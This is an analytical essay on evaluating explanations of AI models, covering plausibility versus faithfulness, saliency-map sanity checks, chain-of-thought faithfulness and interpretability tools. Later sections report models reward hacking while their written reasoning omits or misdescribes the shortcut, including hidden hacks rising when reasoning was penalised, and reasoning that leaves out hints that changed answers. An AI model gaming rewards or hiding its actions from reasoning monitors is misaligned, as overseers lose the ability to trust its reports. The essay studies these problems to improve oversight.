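In a review of papers that introduced new explanation methods, 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation used plausibility, making it the most common of twelve criteria. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023; first titled *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility*) cites this review and recommends that researchers stop using plausibility to evaluate or improve explanation methods. Its main argument assumes that the explanations are already reasonably faithful, so it doesn't depend on the danger of false ones.

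One premise is that the human standard does not depend on the model. When people label a review as negative, their label is a sensible target for a network, because its job is to reproduce such labels. But if they mark the word "dull", they record how *they* would decide, and they would mark the same word if the developers replaced the network with a different one. Wang and Wang give the extreme case of a program that only traces the edges of objects in a photograph. It would do well on the Pointing Game, a common test of whether an explanation's strongest point falls on the object, without using the model at all.

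It follows that plausibility scores can penalise a true explanation. If a network diagnoses patients from text in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful explanation highlights the corner and overlaps with nothing that a radiologist marked. Wang and Wang set out the possible combinations:

| Model's reasoning | Explanation | Plausibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Faithful | High |
| Plausible | Unfaithful | Low |
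| Implausible | Faithful | Low |
| Implausible | Unfaithful | Uncertain |

The second row is too simple, since a program that imitates human explanations could be unfaithful to a sensible model and still score highly. The third row is the important one. Changing the top left pixel's weights in the digit model left its accuracy at 79.51% but lowered its Pointing Game score from 100% to 0%. In another demonstration, Wang and Wang altered photographs too slightly for people to see, until an untrained network classified 99.96% of them correctly. The network evidently did not respond to the objects as a person would, so an explanation that missed them may well have been accurate.

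*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) lists several purposes of human explanations, such as learning, checking someone's reasoning, assigning blame and persuading. Persuasion is a goal of the person who explains. Someone who asks why a model refused them a loan wants to know how it reached the decision, and gains nothing from being persuaded that it was right. Jacovi and Goldberg compare pursuing plausibility when the decision was wrong to turning an innocent mistake into a lie, and conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue. A network doesn't intend to deceive anybody, so the people who trained it to produce convincing explanations are responsible.

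Their example is a model with two parts, a selector that chooses a few words from a review and a predictor that classifies the review from those words alone. An imaginary reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. In the training data, "Iran" was associated with negative reviews more strongly than "disappointed" was, and replacing it with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. But the developers trained the selector to imitate human rationales, and people avoid giving a country as their reason. The selector therefore responds to "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. The selected word matches what a person would have marked but conceals why the model classified the review as negative.

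Training of this kind also makes the score a poor test. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying VXAI* that a measure may stop being reliable once developers optimise for it. We learn little about a selector from its high overlap with human rationales if it was trained to produce that overlap.

Jin and colleagues also argue that plausible explanations make people more willing to accept individual predictions, including wrong ones. For example, suppose a hypothetical classifier is right about 80 of 100 scans, and a doctor accepts a prediction if its explanation looks plausible and otherwise decides alone, with 75% accuracy.

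| | Explanation method A | Explanation method B |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions with a plausible explanation | 80 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong predictions with a plausible explanation | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Scans that the doctor decides alone | 0 | 24 |
| Correct final decisions | 80 | 72 + 18 = 90 |

Method A's explanations are more plausible than method B's (100% against 76%), but the doctor does no better with method A than the classifier does alone. With method B, the doctor and the classifier together outperform either alone, because implausible explanations mostly accompany wrong predictions. Jin and colleagues therefore allow plausibility as an intermediate step. Developers could aim for explanations that are more plausible when the decision is better.

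Helping users make better decisions is a better aim, but it doesn't require faithfulness. In their first paper, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, but the highlights wouldn't describe anything the model did. A developer with such a reliable signal of correctness could instead show users the probability that the prediction is right. This would help them just as much, and nobody would mistake it for an account of the model's reasoning.

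### What the defenders say

The most common defence of plausibility is that people can't use an explanation unless they can relate it to something they know. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that plausibility is important to how people make sense of things, so an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible. Jin and colleagues reply that plausible explanations are sufficient but not necessary for understanding.

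The X-ray example supports Jin and colleagues. A radiologist who sees a highlight on the corner text understands it at once and is alarmed. To understand the highlight, the radiologist needs to recognise what it covers but doesn't need to agree that this is a good basis for a diagnosis. Comprehensibility and justifiability differ in the same way for rules. The defence is a good reason to give explanations in familiar terms, such as words and parts of an image rather than a network's internal numbers, but not to prefer explanations that confirm what people already think.

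*Sensible AI* (2022), which applies Karl Weick's theory of how people make sense of events, treats users' preference for plausible explanations as something designers have to allow for. According to the theory, people look for a good story more than an accurate one, and they are not inclined to search for the accurate explanation among several plausible ones. A radiologist, for example, may not examine a highlight closely even when the model relies on a coincidence in its training data. This preference explains why developers want plausible explanations, but it also makes a false explanation more dangerous when it is plausible, because users are unlikely to catch the error.

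Another defence is that clinicians need plausibility to do their work. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) draws on a study with clinical users and concludes that they verify an AI's decisions and look for errors by judging how plausible its explanations are. A faithful but implausible explanation then exposes a bad model. Wang and Wang agree that explanations should reveal mismatches between the model and human knowledge, and they blame the model for any mismatch.

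The two sides are closer here than their conclusions suggest, because plausibility can be used to judge either the model or the explanation. Clinicians who reject a highlight on the corner of an X-ray are judging the *model*, and the faithful explanation lets them see a problem with it. The objections apply to using plausibility to judge the *explanation*, since researchers who give the explanation method a low score for the same highlight will end up choosing a method that hides the problem.

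The first use depends on knowing that the explanation is faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person who sees an unexpected highlight can't tell whether the model is flawed or the explanation method has failed. A reassuring highlight is ambiguous too, because a faulty method may produce one for a flawed model.

Reviews of the field mostly keep plausibility as a criterion alongside faithfulness. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, include it among their twelve criteria as "coherence", meaning agreement with the user's knowledge and expectations. They also report warnings in the literature that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" does not test its faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues sort measures from 362 publications into 41 groups and include plausibility among the seven criteria in their framework.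 But they treat faithfulness, which they call "fidelity", as the foundation, because without it an explanation could be completely arbitrary. They would consider plausibility only after establishing that the explanation is technically sound.

That order is sensible, though the measures do not always follow it. The largest of the 41 groups, with 119 sources, compares explanations with a known right answer, and Dembinsky and colleagues count it towards both plausibility and faithfulness. In some of these studies, the researchers built the data themselves, so they knew which features a model would have to use. In others, the right answer is only a human rationale. Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that scores based on human rationales tend to reflect plausibility, so a reader has to check where the right answer came from before treating a high score as evidence of faithfulness.

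The case for using plausibility is clearer when an explanation is judged as an argument rather than as a description of a model, because a grader can reasonably ask whether an argument's evidence is believable. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) proposes a scheme for grading written explanations, in which a grader can mark a justification as bad if its evidence is implausible. The paper notes the concern that rewarding plausibility might encourage deception, and says that the scheme is not meant to establish whether an explanation is true.

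### Does the objection apply to rules?

A rule that makes its own predictions, such as IF odor is foul THEN mushroom is poisonous, shows how they are made. Dembinsky and colleagues say that faithfulness applies only when there is an opaque model for the explanation to match, and they suggest measuring predictive performance instead for readable models. The main objection, that a plausible explanation may be unfaithful, therefore does not apply to Kliegr and colleagues' proposal to measure the interpretability of rules by plausibility.

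The other objections do apply to rules, with the data in place of the model. Readers have beliefs about mushrooms that don't come from the records, so they may mark down an accurate rule just as they mark down an accurate explanation. A program that selected rules for their appeal would also reward persuasion. Kliegr and colleagues responded by asking that perceived plausibility agree with the support in the data. That gives rules a standard outside the reader's opinion, as faithfulness does for explanations.

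The rule a reader sees is also not always the rule the program applied. For example, the rules that Sirocchi and colleagues extracted from neural networks sometimes gave a different answer from the network, and even when the answers matched, the network may have reached its answer in another way. These rules need to be tested for faithfulness like any other explanation of a network. Ordered lists of rules have a milder problem, because each rule applies only to cases that the earlier rules did not match. A reader who sees only the third rule therefore has an incomplete account of the prediction.

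Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. Their example is attention, a mechanism that calculates how much weight a network gives each word. Many researchers thought these weights showed which words the network relied on. Later studies cast doubt on this, partly because the network mixes information from different words before it applies the weights. A short list of rules that makes predictions by itself easily passes the test, but a system that only displays something resembling a rule may not.

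### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

If faithfulness has to come first, researchers need a way to measure it, and they have found this harder than measuring plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind the usual tests:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.
- A model that makes similar decisions about similar inputs has reasoned similarly.
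- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

All three are doubtful. Dembinsky and colleagues reject the first outright, citing evidence that models with identical behaviour can have radically different inner workings. The third fails whenever words depend on each other, as in "not disappointed". Jacovi and Goldberg also think no explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They would ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, instead of whether it is faithful.

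The most direct tests remove words and see what happens. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its prediction for the text $x$, and let $R$ be the highlighted words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R \text{ alone}).$$

A faithful highlight should have a high comprehensiveness score, since removing the words that mattered should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. It should also have a *low* sufficiency score, since those words alone should produce nearly the same prediction.

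An explanation of the review that calls a film "dull" and "a waste of money" might highlight only "dull". The model gives the full review a 0.90 probability of being negative. The probability is 0.88 without "dull", because the other phrase remains, and 0.85 with "dull" alone. The sufficiency score is 0.05, which is good because the word is enough to produce the prediction, but the comprehensiveness score is 0.02, which is bad because removing the word barely changes the probability.

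*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In its example, a model scores an input with four features at 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each assign an importance value to every feature. Infidelity, a further measure, is the average squared difference between these importance values and the actual falls in the score. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two features that an explanation ranks highest.

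| Explanation | Importance of features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each measure, and infidelity and comprehensiveness rank the three explanations in opposite orders. Explanation A gets the effect of each individual feature right. But the features it ranks highest, 1 and 2, contribute only 1 point out of 20 when the other two are missing, so A does worst on sufficiency.

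Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures test different statements about the model, rather than measuring a single quantity with errors that better experiments would remove. A reader can take highlighted words to mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. Both statements concern the model's behaviour, and one can be true while the other is false. The word "faithful" does not specify which of them the explanation should convey, so researchers have to decide that from the explanation's purpose before they choose a test. The argument covers tests that change a model's input and observe its output. Someone who thinks that a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation would be disagreeing about what faithfulness is.

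In the digit model, the top left pixel adds the same amount to the total for every digit. A map that highlights the pixel faithfully explains how the model calculated the total for 7, but it is misleading as an explanation of why the model chose 7 over 1, because the pixel made no difference to that choice. If the model converts its totals into probabilities in the usual way, removing the pixel would lower the total for 7 but leave the probability of a 7 unchanged. People who find the map implausible are therefore right if they read it as an explanation of the choice, so the example is weaker evidence against plausibility than Wang and Wang suggest.

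The review of the film about Iran shows a different problem. Researchers commonly accept a highlight as faithful if the predictor saw only the highlighted words. By that standard "disappointed" is a faithful explanation, even though the selector reacted to "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" for this reason. They also describe highlights that work as a code. The selector might mark the beginning of a text for one class and the end for another, and the predictor could then infer the class from the position alone. They trained another program to guess models' decisions from the positions of the highlights alone, and it did better than chance. For one model of film reviews it was right 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions, but the accepted definition of faithfulness would not rule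 that out.

Their remedy is to have the model classify the whole text first and then look for words that produce the same classification on their own. The highlight is then evidence for a decision already made, and readers who understand it that way are not misled. But if "disappointed" alone also produced a negative prediction, it would pass this check, and the influence of "Iran" would stay hidden. Finding out whether the country affected the result would require a different test, such as replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii".

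The choice of test affects the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method from Wells Fargo researchers, which compares the refused applicant with an approved one and divides the difference in their risk scores among the possible reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, each independently. The method splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice that gives two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications.

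That is accurate as a division of responsibility. However, correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons in the notice. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this, but it fails when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad and both are. Correcting one of them then changes nothing, so the penalty would not count toward either factor's rank. The lender has to decide whether the notice should divide responsibility or identify useful corrections, and asking applicants which notice they find more convincing would not settle that.

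## Tests of whether convincing explanations describe the model

Researchers test an explanation by changing something, such as the network's weights, input or training, and checking whether the explanation fits the result, because no experiment observes a network's reasoning directly. In most of these experiments, how convincing an explanation seemed was a poor guide to how well it did on the test. But some also found that explanations in ordinary language contain real information about a model.

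### Heat maps from networks with random weights

The early tests examined explanations of image classifiers, which were usually heat maps marking the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score for a class. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that visual appeal had often guided the design of newer methods, and they tested whether the heat maps depended on the network at all.

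"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports an experiment in which a trained network's weights were replaced with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map of what it had learned should have changed. Gradient maps did change, as did those from GradCAM. But Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it calculates the gradient, produced almost the same picture of a bird from the random network as from the trained one. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM.

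Some other maps changed in ways that are hard to see. One method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. If a black pixel has the value 0 and a bright one 0.9, and their gradients are 3 and −2, the map shows 0 and −1.8. If random weights then change the gradients to −1 and 4, the map shows 0 and 3.6. The bright pixel now counts for the class instead of against it, but both maps leave the black pixel blank and mark the bright one, so they have the same shape. In the experiment, when the comparison included plus and minus signs, the correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the bird was still visible long after that.

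Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7. The networks memorised the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten 0, which would look sensible to anyone who did not know about the shuffling.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of the edge-tracing program in Wang and Wang's example, which marks the object in a photograph regardless of what the network does.

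If a map stays the same when the network's weights are randomised, it cannot describe what the network learned. If the map changes, the result is less conclusive, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the network uses them.

Later work showed that whether a method fails also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures because its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and looked different for a random one. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared passed on a simple artificial dataset. When a photograph contains a single object, a good map may highlight the same area as an outline of the object, so the original test could not always distinguish them.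 *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* still holds that nobody should use a method whose maps are independent of the model.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which convince readers more easily than a heat map does. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested such explanations for counterfactual simulatability, meaning whether a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's answer to a related question. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too.

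The procedure had three steps. A language model wrote questions related to the original one. People who had read the original question, answer and explanation then judged what answer to each new question followed from them, or whether none did. Finally, the researchers put the new questions to the model. Let $C^*$ be the set of questions for which people could infer an answer, $h(x')$ the answer they inferred for question $x'$, and $o(x')$ the model's actual answer. Then

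$$\text{precision} = \frac{\left|\{x' \in C^* : h(x') = o(x')\}\right|}{|C^*|}.$$

If people can infer answers to six of ten new questions and the model gives five of those answers, precision is 5/6, or 83%.

In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that a BLT (a bacon sandwich) would be hard to find in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. The explanation is coherent and its facts are right, but GPT-4 answered no when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there.

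On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, precision ranged from 77% to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Explanations written before the answer were not clearly better than those written afterwards, although reasoning written first might be expected to influence the answer more. To check the method, the researchers made models argue for an answer they had not chosen. Precision fell to 38%, compared with 83% for normal explanations of the same kind, so the test can detect explanations that conflict with a model's behaviour.

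The researchers also asked people to rate each explanation's plausibility, meaning its factual correctness and logical coherence. For each question, they calculated the correlation between plausibility and precision across four explanations. The average over all the questions was 0.012, effectively zero. Different annotators' ratings correlated at 0.388, so people agreed to some extent about which explanations were plausible, but the plausible ones were no better for predicting the model.

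Chen and colleagues' conclusion that noise in the annotations cannot explain this result is too strong, because agreement about plausibility does not show how reliably they measured precision. They generated ten questions per explanation, but people could infer answers to only about six. With six usable questions and a true precision of 80%, the standard error for each explanation is about 16 percentage points, more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the four explanation systems. Noise that large could hide a weak relationship, but it is less likely to have hidden a strong one, which a researcher would need in order to use plausibility ratings instead of testing predictions.

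### Whether written reasoning mentions a hint

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether it is one. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

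This is good evidence that a chain of thought that does not mention the hint leaves out a cause of the answer. The two versions of a question differed only in the hint, so the hint very probably influenced the answer. A chain of thought that does mention the hint is weaker evidence that the explanation is accurate, because it could still misdescribe how the hint affected the answer.

Planted hints are also a narrow test. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hase and Potts in which a method for making explanations more faithful produced a gain of 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 points on more general questions. A model that does well on hints may therefore have learned to mention hints without getting better at explaining its other answers.

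Another difficulty is that more capable models may stop falling for hints, which leaves a test that relies on tricking them with nothing to measure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem and instead measures how much useful information an explanation adds.

### Evidence that models' explanations are informative

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model received short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might leave, and gave a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. Five language models then predicted that model's answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar cases came from real datasets and differed from the original in at most two features. The test used 7,000 pairs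 of cases.

Write $A_0$ for the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ for their accuracy with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 78%, the gain is 0.08/0.30, or about 27% of the possible improvement. Subtracting the accuracy without explanations matters because predictors can often guess a model's answer from the case alone. Chen and colleagues' precision figures lack such a baseline, so they do not measure how much people learned from the explanations.

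Every model's explanations helped predictors, raising their accuracy by between 4 and 11 percentage points, with normalised gains of 11% to about 37%. The result also held when predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users.

An explanation might help only because it contains general knowledge about heart disease. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. This is the best evidence here that an explanation in fluent, ordinary language can describe something specific to the model that wrote it.

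Some explanations were seriously misleading, though. In about 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Many readers would find the principle reasonable and, from the first answer alone, would have no reason to suspect that the principle did not determine the choice.

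When models predicted income, their explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead if the two cases differed in education, and about 1.25 times as likely if they differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had no such effect, so the failures did not mostly look like concealed prejudice. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty describing how they use the most relevant features.

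The experiment shows that the explanations help predict the results of a computation, but not that they describe its steps. The researchers also did not examine whether the more convincing explanations helped more. The predictors were language models, so people might gain less, although correct highlights did help people predict the simulated AI in Baer and colleagues' experiment.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility, or whether an explanation helps users achieve a goal, as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation could help users with one goal, such as predicting a model's behaviour, but not with another, such as catching its errors. For example, an accurate account of the false assumptions about heart disease behind a model's diagnoses would help a reader predict those diagnoses, but only a reader who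 knew the assumptions were false could use it to catch the errors.

### What training can do to written reasoning

Recent experiments suggest that convincing reasoning is not always accurate, and that rewarding a model for reasoning that reads well can make the reasoning less informative. The experiments concern reward hacking, where a model gets a high grade by a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, it might write code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

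Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while the frequency of hacking-related terms in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

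These percentages measure different things. Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start and the number of hacks also rose by 26%.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On these assumptions, mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%, while unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Counting suspicious words in the reasoning would have shown a 61% improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

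A model can avoid a penalty on reasoning that mentions a shortcut either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it, and training reinforces whichever change raises the grade. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline. These were only two runs, one of them small, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

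The test looks for evidence of hacking in the solutions, so it has the advantage over asking a model about its shortcuts that it can reveal hacks the reasoning omits. However, it can only detect hacks that leave recognisable signs in the solutions.

Reasoning can also become misleading even when nobody penalises what it mentions. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with openly available models, some of which included a KL penalty, a common device that lowers a model's reward as its next-word probabilities move away from those it had before training. With the penalty, models learned to hack, but their chains of thought described actually solving the problem. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* attributes a finding of this kind to Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI),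 who used Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS models on programming tasks.

A likely reason is that the original model wrote about solving problems, so the penalty favours reasoning that still looks like that. The shortcut may require only a small change to the final code. If so, pressure to keep the reasoning ordinary was enough to stop it from matching what the model did.

These two results don't show that all training on explanations has this effect. The Google run penalised mentioning a behaviour, and the KL penalty rewarded resemblance to earlier text. A developer could instead reward explanations that help others predict the model's behaviour, as Chen and colleagues suggest. This would at least tie the reward to what the model does.

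### Labels for features of random networks

Other methods look inside the network. While a language model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of components called features. A person or another model then labels each feature, for example as "legal language", based on the passages where it is most active. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards only accurate rebuilding. Features don't have to be understandable, so their meaning comes from the labelling.

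Researchers usually test a label by checking whether it predicts where the feature will be active in new text. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) applied the whole procedure to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Yet their features got interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models.

The labels may still have been accurate. Even a random network responds differently to different words, so one of its features might really be active mainly on legal terms. The experiment shows that a readable label with a good score is not evidence that the network learned the concept, let alone that it uses the concept to produce answers. Adebayo and colleagues' heat maps have a similar problem, because an outline of a bird can accurately describe the photograph without showing what the network learned.

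To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers can change the feature and watch the output. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" was active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong label would probably have led to a different result, so the experiment could have refuted the explanation. Such experiments take a lot of effort for each prompt, so researchers want automatic descriptions.

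### The dispute over natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, introduced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in 2026, turns an activation directly into English. It uses two modified copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description made up of a few short fragments. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the original activation. Training rewards the pair for minimising $\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2$, the squared distance between the activation and the estimate.

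Their success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many activations. Always guessing $\bar{h}$ scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. For three Claude models, the scores were about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argue that such a score shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the description is true. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has one activation for artificial-looking test prompts and another for ordinary ones. If the verbaliser always writes "the model believes it is being tested" for the first, the reconstructor can recover that activation perfectly. It could do so equally well from "the prompt looks artificial", so both descriptions would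 get the same score, although only one of them attributes a belief to the model.

A separate part of the training also makes the descriptions readable. The verbaliser first learns from summaries written by Claude, and a KL penalty then keeps its style close to them. Without these measures, it could drift into a code that only the reconstructor could decode. The training would produce fluent English whether or not a description was accurate, so fluency is no sign of accuracy.

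The original researchers themselves list limitations, including invented details, and they checked their main findings by other methods. In one case, the description of an activation at the end of a line of verse mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the next line with "mouse" about half the time, so the description must have captured something that affected the choice of rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept that interventions like this show a causal connection, but they do not think that connection settles whether the state is a belief, a plan or something else.

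In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes switched languages, and the descriptions suggested that it was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. Nothing in the prompt supported this, so a reader judging by plausibility might have dismissed it. The researchers searched the training data and found faulty examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. Šekrst and Geld are right that reconstruction cannot verify a description, but the researchers could confirm this discovery by examining the training data.

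### Testing internal explanations on ordinary behaviour

Successful cases do not show how often a method helps, so Karvonen and colleagues tested whether descriptions of a model's internal activity help predict the effect of changing its prompt. They built a program that looks for unexpected answers, many of them responses to real users' prompts, and investigates each one by editing the prompt and collecting new answers.

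For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short function that picks a random number. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min" but did not act as a maximum and minimum, and the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. It made this error in only 1 of 30 answers when the inputs were named "a" and "b", so the misleading names were evidently the main cause.

The program also writes an explanation of each behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues say these explanations are often compelling, but they expect many to be partly wrong, so they score only the measured effects of the edits. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims are also plausible, because the program chose to test each one as a hypothesis.

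Claude Opus 4.8 then judged which claims were true. In one condition it was given only the original exchange. In the others it could also use a tool that reads the target model's activations: a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about activations. None of the tools improved its predictions for either target model. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

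The tools did change individual predictions, sometimes for the better, but in other cases they misled the predictor or left out what mattered. Their output usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural language autoencoder explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour. A reader who saw "parameter names" and "wrong range" side by side might easily assume a connection and find the explanation convincing, even if the claim were false.

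The descriptions could still be true despite this result. A true description doesn't help a predictor that could already work it out from the exchange. The test also did not let the predictor change activations, which is how researchers confirmed the "Texas" feature. Similar tools clearly helped in earlier experiments where researchers had trained a model to have a hidden quirk. These tools may be better at revealing one strong, unusual tendency than at explaining ordinary mistakes.

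Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models to predict their own behaviour. After answering a prompt, a model had to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed its answer, and training rewarded predictions that matched the measured result. These yes-or-no predictions are less satisfying to read than explanations but much easier to check. The trained models became much better at the task, including on prompts from a different source and on planted hints, which were not part of the training. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and mixed results.
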